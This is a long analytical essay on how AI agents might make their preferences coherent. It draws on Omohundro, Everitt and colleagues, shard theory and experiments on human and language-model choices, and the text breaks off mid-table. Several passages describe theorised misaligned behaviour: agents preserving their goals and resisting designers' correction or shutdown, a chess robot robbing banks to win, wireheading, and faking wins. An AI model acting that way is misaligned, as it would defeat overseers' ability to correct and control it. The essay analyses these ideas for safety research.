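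Ngo expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people because they have more room to store complicated values, so he doubts that they would reduce everything to an absurdly simple goal. He was predicting the behaviour of systems that did not yet exist, and he describes his account as vague in places. Under his account, the agent must still decide how much change to accept for the sake of simplicity, which is the kind of trade-off that making its preferences coherent was supposed to settle.

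### Appealing to an ideal version of the agent

If each method gives a different answer, the agent might ask what it would want under ideal conditions, with full information, clear thinking and no inconsistencies. Many people think that what someone would want under those conditions determines what they should value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this view attractive, but argues that it can't give the authoritative standard some people hope for.

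One of his examples is a traveller who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York. He supposes that if she thought about her losses from trading tickets, she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third. This is plausible for one traveller, but her circular preferences fit two other rankings equally well, so something else about her or the way she reflects must explain why she would reach this one.

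Carlsmith traces the difficulty to how people's minds work. If an agent had a utility function written in some identifiable part of its program, we could give it more information and intelligence while keeping that part fixed, and then check that its values had survived. People's values are more of a jumble, and the ideal process is supposed to turn the jumble into something coherent. We can't check its result against the person's true values, because on this view their true values are whatever the process produces. The same is true of a train assistant that has only the £20 rule.

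He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. If an altruist's ideal process includes reading it, she will become an egoist and think the book opened her eyes. If it doesn't, she will remain an altruist and think the book brainwashes people. Either way, she will approve of how she turned out, as each of the repaired agents does.

Carlsmith considers three ways of deciding which process is the right one. The first is to use a standard that is independent of the agent's attitudes, and the best candidate is full information. This would correct factual mistakes, but the train assistant already knows every fare and journey time and still has circular preferences. The second is to let the agent's present attitudes decide. Its opinions about how to reflect would then take priority over its opinions about trains, and they may be too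 vague or inconsistent to pick out a process. The third is to use the attitudes the agent would have after an ideal process of reflection, but it would need to know which process was ideal before it could find out what those attitudes were.

He concludes that people can treat the results of some processes as more authoritative than those of others, but have to do some of the choosing themselves. An agent could make this less arbitrary by adopting only the preferences on which several methods agree. For example, A ranks above both B and C whether the agent drops the weakest comparison, uses least squares or applies Armstrong's formula. An agent that trusts all three methods could therefore adopt those two preferences and leave B and C unranked relative to each other. But if it also consulted the method that counts reversed comparisons, it could no longer settle which option comes first, because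 that method allows any of the three to do so.

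## How an agent behaves once its preferences are coherent

An agent that has repaired its preferences may resist further changes to them. In "The Basic AI Drives", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will come to represent their goals as utility functions and act more like rational economic agents. He also argued that almost all of them will then protect those utility functions from modification.

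### Becoming rational and staying the same

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, starts its argument for becoming rational with an agent whose preferences among three cities form a circle, so it wastes energy driving between them. Economic competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that others already exploit. But a system that examines its own design can consider every possible weakness, and Omohundro expects it to remove any it can fix without using too many resources.

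The argument for preserving a utility function is that an agent maximising it will usually do worse by that function if its later self maximises a different one. In one example, a malicious arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, and the agent then works against what it used to want.

Omohundro allows some exceptions, in which an agent would change its own utility function. An agent whose utility function refers to its own stored copy could score higher by altering that copy. If the function is very large, the agent might delete parts it never expects to use. It might also openly adopt a taste for retaliation to deter others from harming it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. In the last two cases, the agent gives up part of its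 utility function because it expects this to serve the original function better.

An agent needs a utility function before it can make that comparison. Omohundro assumes that a system already has goals, perhaps only implicit in a complicated algorithm, and that it has to make them explicit. The train assistant has no utility function to make explicit, because its preferences are circular. If it could become an assistant that ranks the slow train first, it couldn't reject the change because its utility would fall. The argument that an agent will preserve its utility function therefore doesn't apply to it yet.

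An agent's preferences could influence how they develop even before they are settled. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent learning its values must start with some motivation, or it would have no reason to learn. If it acts while it learns, its current values can affect which values it ends up with at many points along the way. These influences may conflict if the agent's preferences are circular, because each possible way of removing the circle can go against one of its existing preferences.

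If both of Omohundro's claims hold, the first repair an agent makes to its preferences may become permanent. Suppose the agent from the previous section, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, drops its weakest comparison, C over A, and adopts utilities of 5 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. A week later it meets a good argument for ranking B first, C second and A third. Like the ranking it adopted, this one reverses only one of its original comparisons. But the agent now expects that switching would lead it to choose B when it could have A, losing 3 units of utility each time by its current measure, so it rejects the argument.

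### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument for preservation succeeds. At each step in their model, an agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function or policy that will govern its next step. Its choices depend on how it values the future.

Let uₜ be the agent's current utility function and uₜ₊₁ the one it chooses for the next step. Q is the value of an action, V is the value of everything that follows, E is an average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less.

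| Value function | Value of an action | Assumption about later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV], with each later step scored by the function the agent will have then | Its present policy makes them, although the result is the same if the new policy does |
| Ignorant | Q = E[uₜ + γV], with every step scored by the present function | Its present policy makes them, whatever it modifies |
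| Realistic | Q = E[uₜ + γV], with every step scored by the present function | The policy it changes into makes them |

Suppose the train assistant has made its preferences coherent and now assigns a utility of 1 to the fast train, 0.6 to the middle train and 0 to the slow train. On Sunday night, before making ten bookings, it can rewrite this utility function. The fast train has seats on half the days, and the other two always have seats. For simplicity, we ignore discounting.

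If the assistant keeps its current utility function, it expects to book five fast trains and five middle ones, for a total utility of 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 8. It could instead adopt a function that scores the slow train 1 and the others less, and book the slow train every time. Or it could adopt a function that scores every train 1. It would then have no reason to choose one train over another, so suppose it books the middle train because the timetable lists it first.

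| Change on Sunday | Later bookings | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Five fast, five middle | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Prefer the slow train | Ten slow | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Score every train 1 | Ten middle | 10 | 8 | 6 |

A hedonistic assistant rewrites its utility function, because either new function is easier to satisfy. An ignorant assistant is indifferent to rewriting it, because it expects to keep booking as before whatever it does to its code. Only the realistic assistant has a reason to keep its current function.

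Everitt and colleagues prove a result for each type of agent. For a hedonistic agent, no plan has a higher value than setting its utility function to the maximum for every possible history. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to make its utility function always return 1. It no longer needs to win at chess, and in the worst case its only remaining goal is to survive and keep receiving that score. An ignorant agent may or may not modify itself, and could damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only switch to policies that do equally well by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches.

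The result for realistic agents has limits even within the model. The chess program would keep its utility function, but it might still tamper with the chessboard software to make it appear to be winning. Everitt and colleagues also call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original utility functions, because by definition these agents judge the future by those functions. The theorem also shows that the changes they make to themselves will not undermine this performance.

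Bill Hibbard's earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), proposed defining utility over a learned model of the environment, to stop agents from deceiving themselves by altering their own observations. It also argued that, under some usual assumptions, such agents wouldn't choose to modify their utility functions. But Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proof shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is true of ignorant agents too. In the table above, an ignorant assistant that stays as it is unless a change scores strictly higher will be safe, but one that breaks ties by tossing a coin may book ten slow trains. The later theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties.

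### Which assumptions a reflecting agent breaks

The theorem for realistic agents relies on several assumptions, and reflection puts most of them in doubt.

| Assumption | A reflecting agent |
|---|---|
| The agent starts with a utility function that scores each step between 0 and 1, and it adds up the discounted scores | Has no such function while its preferences are circular or have gaps |
| Its starting policy is exactly optimal | Has limited time to think and makes mistakes |
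| Neither its utilities nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications themselves | May care which preferences it has |
| It knows how each action would modify it | Often can't predict what it will conclude |
| Nobody else modifies it | May have a developer or user who does |

The model also assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time. This is more freedom than is realistic, but it makes the theorem stronger, because an agent with fewer opportunities to change itself is no more likely to make a harmful change.

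Jeffrey's smoker has a complete utility function but violates the assumption about modifications. He assigns a utility of 4 to smoking while preferring to smoke, and 6 to abstaining while preferring to abstain. Suppose a pill would make him prefer to abstain, and he expects to act on whichever preference he has. He takes the pill because his current utility function ranks the outcome with the pill at 6 and the outcome without it at 4. His preference between smoking and abstaining then reverses, but his utility function stays the same. An agent with higher-order preferences can therefore keep its utility function and still have reason to change some of the preferences within it.

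Whether a coherent agent keeps reflecting depends on what it counts as its utility function. Suppose the assistant that was 60% confident it cared mainly about speed adopts its average utilities, 6 for the fast train and 3.2 for the slow one, as its utility function. If it reflected further, it would book the fast train with probability 0.6 and the slow train with probability 0.4. Under the adopted function, that is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3.2 = 4.88. Booking the fast train now is worth 6, so the assistant has a reason to stop reflecting. If it had kept separate utilities for each hypothesis and treated reflection as evidence about which was true, reflecting would still be worth 9.2.

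Everitt and colleagues make the same point about agents that learn their values. If learning changes the utility function that a realistic agent uses to judge the future, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It will also resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. An agent can avoid making its first repair permanent by treating it as a provisional estimate. But it then has to believe that a correct answer exists, and it needs a common scale for comparing the possible answers.

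*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes the assumption that the agent optimises perfectly. The agent chooses a plan whose expected utility, with discount factor γ, is at most ε below the best available. After t steps, its expected loss from then on can reach ε/γᵗ⁻¹, capped at 1/(1 − γ), the most utility it could ever get.

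With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent could get at most 10. The possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps, and by step 67 the agent could be losing everything. Because of discounting, a loss of 10 at step 67 counts as only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0095, when viewed from the start. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore accept a modification that makes its later self useless.

Imperfect knowledge is much less dangerous in this model than imperfect optimisation. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however often it can modify itself. So a newly coherent agent that made a small mistake when repairing its preferences would preserve the mistake without making it worse, while one that was slightly careless in pursuing its goals could drift far from them. These are worst cases, and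 Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate. They also think that knowing the size of its own errors might not help the agent, because it could make equally large errors when reasoning about them.

### Whether a rational agent may drop a goal

All of this assumes that an agent should judge the future by the goals it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Instrumental Rationality*, 2013). In their view, an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because by the time the goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it.

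In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic tests this with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic thinks she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that end.

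Southan and his co-authors reply that a goal is unlike other means. Marian would be irrational to throw away her paint, because she would still have the goal when she found she couldn't pursue it. If she loses the goal, she never fails at anything she is trying to do. The critic answers that a person is irrational when they omit a necessary means, whether or not they still have the goal when they fail.

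The critic is right about an agent whose utility depends only on the colour of the wall on the second day. If a blue wall is worth 1 and an unfinished wall is worth 0, Marian's expected utility is higher if she presses the button. But the axioms of expected utility theory don't require her to value outcomes that way. She could also assign 1 to an unfinished wall that she no longer wants blue, since nothing she wants has gone wrong. She would then be indifferent between finishing the wall and dropping the goal, and her preferences would be just as coherent.

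Another commenter distinguishes two kinds of agent. One maximises the expected total of V₀(sₜ), which scores each future state sₜ by the values the agent has now, and it preserves those values. The other maximises the expected total of Vₜ(sₜ), which scores each state by the values the agent will have then, and it is hedonistic. Southan says that his argument isn't about hedonistic agents, because dropping a goal need not satisfy anything. He agrees that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values, but objects that this has to come from how they are built and doesn't follow from instrumental rationality.

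Southan also applies the argument to coherence. Suppose a person values consistency for its own sake, then decides it doesn't matter and adopts inconsistent values. On his view, this person hasn't been instrumentally irrational, and neither has an AI that does the same. If he is right, an agent that made its preferences coherent could later abandon coherence without breaking any rule of instrumental rationality. It might still have practical reasons to stay coherent, including the money it would otherwise lose.

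### How reform might change behaviour

Grace's reply to Shah was that an agent whose internal preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if a utility function fits its past behaviour. She adds that coherence doesn't have to rule out any behaviour to matter, because it can make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. Grace offers four hypotheses about the direction of the change:

1. Reformed agents will resemble their former selves but have less conflict among their preferences.
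2. They will waste less, so on average they will push more forcefully towards their goals.
3. Because they keep roughly the same concerns and waste less, individual agents will generally become more goal-directed as they reform.
4. Reform will rarely produce an agent with an odd or aimless utility function, such as one that wants only to carry out a particular series of twitches.

She uses "goal-directed" in roughly its intuitive sense, which includes acting similarly across situations and accumulating resources. To illustrate the hypothesis about waste, she describes two people who want to go to different places and take turns driving. If one drives north at 60 miles an hour for three hours and the other drives south at the same speed for two, they cover 300 miles but end up only 60 miles from where they started. They would have got much further if they had settled on either direction.

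The claim that each individual agent becomes more goal-directed is less certain. Grace supports the claim by combining the first and second hypotheses. It matters that the agent's new preferences resemble its old ones, because an agent that swapped its interest in coloured balls for a wish to ride a dolphin might be perfectly coherent but achieve very little in a world without dolphins.

How an agent behaves after reform depends heavily on the method, as the repairs in the previous section show. Dropping one comparison would make the train assistant pursue its remaining preferences more consistently, as Grace expects. But redescribing its options would leave its behaviour the same, and a least-squares fit with equal preference strengths would leave it indifferent between the three trains. Grace lists indifference to everything among the unlikely results of reform, but here a standard statistical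 method produces indifference on a small scale. The assistant would still prefer to pay less for the same seat, but its preferences would guide its choice between trains less than before.

Grace calls her hypotheses initially plausible guesses, and says they point at least weakly towards risk from advanced AI. She doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make people coherent over hundreds of thousands of years, since they still make the choices Allais described. But computers have sometimes done quickly what took people that long, so she thinks it is hard to draw conclusions about AI from the human case. The pressure can also come from outside the agent, since developers may want a less wasteful system and coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones.

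### Values that depend on context

The strongest objection to this picture is that capable agents will never adopt a single global ranking. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (DragonGod, 2023) defines a strongly coherent agent as one with unchangeable final goals, whose decisions approximately maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. The post argues that people and animals are not strongly coherent, and that deep learning systems are unlikely to be.

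The post favours shard theory, an account of how values form that alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner helped to develop. It treats values as influences on decisions. Particular contexts activate these influences, and reinforcement strengthens or weakens them. The post also draws on evolution. Fear, play and friendship probably spread because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but people and other mammals now seem to value them for their own sake. Selection for a single criterion therefore produced many separate values and no general drive to maximise that criterion. DragonGod describes all this as low-confidence speculation.

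Agents of this kind can still avoid waste. Turner gives the example of someone who cares about both dogs and diamonds and uses utility as a measure to avoid wasting resources that could have brought more of either. This person need not use the same utility function in every context. A commenter on the post similarly expects agents to resolve conflicts among the things they currently care about without becoming utility maximisers globally, because becoming one would mean modifying themselves against their existing preferences.

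That argument uses Omohundro's case for preserving values to challenge his case for becoming rational. If an agent has reason to protect its current values, it also has reason to refuse a reform that would replace many of them with one simple function. DragonGod asks a critic whether they would take a pill that made them maximise such a function. But the argument is strongest against drastic reforms. An agent could still accept a repair that changed one comparison in a circular set of preferences and kept everything else.

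Values that depend on context can also be coherent. Suppose the assistant will pay up to £20 to save an hour on a work trip and up to £10 on a leisure trip. A utility function that takes account of the kind of trip fits both rates. Suppose it then pays £18 to save an hour on a work trip and refuses to pay £12 to save an hour on a leisure trip. Doing the reverse would have saved its user the same time for £6 less. The assistant has wasted that £6, and has a mistake to correct, only if an hour is worth the same to the user on both trips.

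Grace similarly concedes that an agent that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays faces no obvious internal pressure to change. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to reform the agent.

The comments on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* contain two stronger objections. The first is that an agent with context-dependent values could leave itself unchanged and build a separate utility maximiser, much as people with messy values are building AI. The second is that designers could deliberately make a fixed-goal maximiser by placing any capable mind inside a loop that evaluates plans, even if the result was inefficient at first. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligent system directly, and that the search processes people use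 instead don't produce utility maximisers. This reply is a reason to doubt that utility maximisers will appear by default, but it is weaker evidence about what future engineers or AI systems could build if they tried.

Another commenter describes a language model trained only to predict text as coherent in a different sense, because its behaviour in one context doesn't undermine its behaviour in another. Its utility function, however, would concern only its next outputs. If this description is accurate, a system can be highly coherent without having any plans for the world. The commenter expects training with narrower rewards to leave more room for distant goals.

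### Trades, resources and correction

An agent that wants more money and has stable, transitive preferences won't pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. This follows fairly directly from coherence, but other predictions about coherent agents need assumptions beyond the axioms.

| Predicted behaviour | What it needs besides coherence |
|---|---|
| Keeping its utility function | It values outcomes that come after the change, judges them by its present function, and foresees how the change would affect its choices |
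| Acquiring resources | More resources would help with what it values, it can get them at an acceptable cost, and its utility function doesn't count heavily against the means |
| Resisting correction or shutdown | It expects a lower score by its present function if people succeed, and it has an affordable way to stop them |
| Pursuing any particular goal | A source for that goal, since the axioms supply none |

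Omohundro's best-known example is a robot whose goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, and it can't play if someone unplugs it. Omohundro infers that it will break into computers, rob banks and resist being switched off, because its utility function gives no weight to the harm this causes. He describes such drives as tendencies that an agent will act on unless something explicitly counteracts them, and he recommends building systems with cooperative goals.

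A shorter-term goal can remove an agent's incentive to avoid being switched off. Suppose one assistant cares only about finding the cheapest train today, and another wants to keep its user's fares as low as possible over the next hundred trips. Both have coherent preferences. If someone switches them off tonight, after today's booking, the first assistant loses nothing it cares about. If the second expects to save its user £15 a trip, it loses £1,500 in expected savings, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

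Philosophers also dispute whether an agent would seek power just because power would be useful to it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments that agents will seek power because it is valuable for many different goals. An action can make an agent more likely to achieve a goal but have drawbacks that outweigh this benefit. For example, an assistant booking a train could commit a burglary to pay for a faster one, but a coherent assistant that gives any serious weight to the law would book the slower train instead.

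The same applies to correction. Suppose the assistant values an hour at £20, and its user tells it to use £10 instead. The £70 fast train is £10 better than the £40 slow one at the old rate and £10 worse at the new one. If the £20 rate is part of the assistant's utility function, it counts the correction as a loss of £10 on every such trip. If its utility function is to give the user the train the user values most, and it trusts what the user has said, it counts the correction as a gain of £10 a trip, so it has good reason to accept it.

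## What people and language models do when they reconsider their choices

In some experiments, researchers show people that two of their choices break an axiom, explain why the axiom seems reasonable, and let them choose again. They have often done this with Allais's pair of choices, which break the independence axiom.

### The Allais choices

Many people prefer Allais's certain $2,400 to the gamble, but prefer the 33% chance of $2,500 to the 34% chance of $2,400. The conflict between these choices is easier to see if one ticket, drawn from a hundred, decides what each option pays.

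| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble | $2,500 | $0 | $2,400 |
| 34% chance of $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| 33% chance of $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option someone picks. On the other 34 tickets, the two pairs are identical. According to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom, people should ignore outcomes that two options share, so anyone who takes the certain $2,400 should also take the 34% chance of $2,400. Savage himself made Allais's choices when he first saw the problem. He then laid the gambles out in a table like this one, decided that one of his preferences was a mistake, and reversed it.

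Someone can follow this argument and still keep both choices. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 10 to $2,400, 10.4 to $2,500 and 0 to getting nothing, but −5 to getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400. The certain sum is worth 10, and the gamble is worth 0.33 × 10.4 + 0.66 × 10 + 0.01 × (−5) = 9.98. In the second pair, the 33% chance of $2,500 is worth 3.43 and the 34% chance of $2,400 is worth 3.40. Both of Allais's choices maximise expected utility because this person treats two ways of getting nothing as different outcomes, as Broome's traveller did with two ways of staying at home.

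In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would change their minds as Savage had. They gave a small group of subjects a hypothetical version of Allais's problem. Subjects who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for it, and those who had followed it read an argument against it. When everyone chose again, the most common pattern of choices still broke the principle.

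Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people and gave them real incentives to choose what they preferred. The violations again persisted after people saw the argument for the principle, so a small sample and imaginary money don't explain the 1974 result.

### People who endorse the axioms first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which general rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and gave them incentives to report this. The same people then chose between lotteries, and some of their choices conflicted with the rules they had picked. When Nielsen and Rehbeck let them reconsider, many revised their choices to fit the rules.

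The rules included six axioms, among them transitivity and independence, and six control rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60.0% of subjects selected all six axioms and another 17.3% selected five, while 64.5% selected none of the control rules. The average subject selected about 5.1 axioms and 0.7 control rules. Only 0.9% selected all twelve rules, so most people weren't just agreeing with every rule they saw.

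In a 2019 draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck reported that a majority of participants wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices, and concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. In the published abstract, they refer more cautiously to "many individuals" rather than a majority. In a shorter online experiment, they found that such mistakes correlated with response times and measures of cognition.

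The two kinds of experiment may produce different results because they create different conflicts. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts the designs. Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced the axioms in abstract terms and asked people whether they endorsed them before pointing out any inconsistency. People could then revise either the endorsement or the choice. Humphrey and Kruse instead confronted people directly.

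Someone who has chosen to follow a rule has something like a higher-order preference for choices that obey it, so breaking the rule is a failure by their own standards. A subject who has only read Savage's argument may never have wanted to follow his principle, so the argument has to make the principle attractive as well as show that the subject's choices conflict with it. The undecided train assistant had a similar problem, because it could see that its preferences were circular but had not accepted that they should be transitive.

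But a person might approve of independence in the abstract without realising that it forbids them to value certainty in the way they do. They might also change a choice because they have just declared a rule and want to appear consistent, as people may accept a big sign in their yard after agreeing to a small one.

The experiments also covered different axioms. Slovic and Tversky, and later Humphrey and Kruse, tested independence, the axiom that the Allais choices violate. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested six axioms, and someone could willingly correct a violation of transitivity while still defending the Allais choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall result is therefore good evidence that people often treat incoherence as a mistake, but weaker evidence that further thought would lead people to satisfy every axiom.

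### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Researchers can ask a language model to make thousands of choices and look for a utility function that fits them. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 510 statements about the world in 30 categories, repeatedly gave models two of them, and asked which one the models preferred. They reported that a utility function could represent the answers, that the answers were stable and transitive, and that larger models were more coherent.

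In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too weak a test. They wanted to know whether the preferences would extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer A⁺, an improved version of A, to B. If it prefers A to B and A⁺ to A, but B to A⁺, its preferences are circular.

They built their test from statements in the earlier study:

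1. They kept statements with a quality that could get better or worse, which left 181 statements, and screened these further.
2. For each statement that remained, a language model wrote three weaker and three stronger versions. Together with the original in the middle, these made a seven-step ladder. The instructions for writing ladders gave the example of a generator that could range from poor quality to excellent.
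3. People reviewed the ladders and identified 35 that needed revision. A second language model then checked whether the steps were in a clear order and changed only the intended quality. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.
4. Each model under test compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. It made each comparison 20 times, ten times in each order.

For one ladder and one outside statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, which record how often the model chose each step of the ladder over the outside statement. The curve passes if p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇, meaning that an improvement never makes the model choose the ladder statement less often. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% pass, but they would fail if the fifth were 45%, because it would be lower than the fourth. With 100 ladders and 30 outside statements, each model produces 3,000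 curves, and its monotonicity score is the percentage that pass.

The average score over 16 model configurations was 59.5%, but when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher step 97.3% of the time on average. The models therefore identified the better of two statements, but the better one often won fewer comparisons against a third statement than the worse one did.

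The table shows the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, a model writes out its thinking before it answers. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant trend.

| Model | Monotonicity, reasoning off | Monotonicity, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
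| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning improved monotonicity by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models. It helped much less in two other models and lowered it in GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

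Larger models didn't show the same improvement. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger Standard model whether reasoning was on or off, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than Standard without it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.4 Standard with it. The effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this training could make the small models more coherent. They also used a different measure from those of Mazeika and colleagues, so coherence could still rise with scale on the older tests.

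The monotonicity score has a weakness, because a flat curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would win exactly ten of each 20 comparisons at every step and score 100% without expressing any preference. A flat curve can also be coherent, if the outside statement is so good that no version of the ladder statement could beat it. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in all six models, so some of the improvement in monotonicity may come from flatter curves.

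A failed curve doesn't prove that a model has circular preferences either. The model has to answer "A" or "B", so it can't report that it has no preference. If it had a preferential gap between the outside statement and several steps of the ladder, it might pick step four over the outside statement and the outside statement over step five, without having a preference in either case. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models usually gave nearly the same answer every time. This is weak evidence of a firm preference, because the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero. At that setting, a model would repeat an arbitrary choice almost as reliably as a considered one.

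The fitted preferences were still useful for prediction. A simple statistical model used the step of the ladder and the outside statement to predict wins and losses in comparisons that were not used to fit it. Given a random win and a random loss, it rated the win as more likely about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the steps. So a utility function can help to predict what these models choose while misdescribing many of their individual comparisons, as it did for the train assistant.

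Monotonicity also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average score was 89% for the four ladders about life and species, 43% for the one about religion and 39% for the three about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data, which is plausible, but eight ladders are little evidence for it.

Some models compare statements more consistently when they think longer about each pair, but this does not show that they revise their preferences. They considered each pair separately, without seeing their earlier answers or learning that any of them conflicted. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects knew that their choices conflicted and had to decide what to change.

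### Choices between investments

Language models look more coherent when the options differ only in a few numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. In one example, option A returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter.

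Before it answers, a language model gives every possible next word or symbol an internal score, called a logit. If uA and uB are the scores for the two letters and τ is the temperature, the relative odds of the two answers are

P(A)/P(B) = exp((uA − uB)/τ).

Buchanan and Foster show that this rule has the same form as a standard economic model in which people maximise utility with random errors. They therefore treat the scores as utilities. They read the scores directly when they could inspect a model's internal computation, and estimated them from repeated answers when the developer kept that computation hidden.

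The score for the letter "A" may also reflect a habit of answering "A", so the researchers checked whether the score behaved like a utility. The models' rankings of investments were almost perfectly transitive, and the models rejected plainly worse investments and responded smoothly to small changes in risk and return. But moving an option within the list could change the value a model gave it. Adding a third investment that was worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other.

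These effects can leave a ranking intact. Suppose uA exceeds uB by 2 at a temperature of 1, so the model picks A about 88% of the time. If reordering the options reduces the difference to 0.5, it picks A only 62% of the time but still ranks A first. If the difference had started at 0.3, the same shift of 1.5 would have reversed the ranking. Buchanan and Foster find that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable, and that their strength is unstable but affects its choices only when it is close to indifferent.

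These models could rank investments consistently by trading risk against return at a steady rate. The ladders involved comparing statements about money, politics, religion and human wellbeing, where a single rate is much harder to find. A steady rate resembles Baumann's condition for avoiding circular preferences, which is that differences on every criterion add up. A model's transitive ranking of investments is therefore weak evidence that its other preferences are coherent.

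All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched the targets they set. So a developer can give a model a utility function for a narrow set of choices without the model reflecting on them.

Other evidence suggests that a model's stated values vary around a fairly stable centre. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked 106 language models 150,000 questions each, using scenarios based on a large international survey of people's values. Answers varied when they repeated a question, so they represented each model by a distribution of answers instead of a single position. For 11 of 21 representative models, this distribution was narrower than that of any national group in the survey. The stable centre could be a settled preference or just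 a reliable way of answering surveys, and a model with some control over its instructions might not stay near it.

### Models that rewrite their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models control over their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, try it out in test conversations and then adopt it, or declare that no further change was worthwhile. After adopting a prompt, it wrote a note to its successor and the process began again.

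Stroganov ran each model three times with no assigned goal, three times with the goal of making itself happier, and three times with the goal of making itself better in whatever way it chose. Most of the 54 runs were limited to 20 rounds. The table shows how many runs ended because the model decided to stop.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71.6% |
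| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
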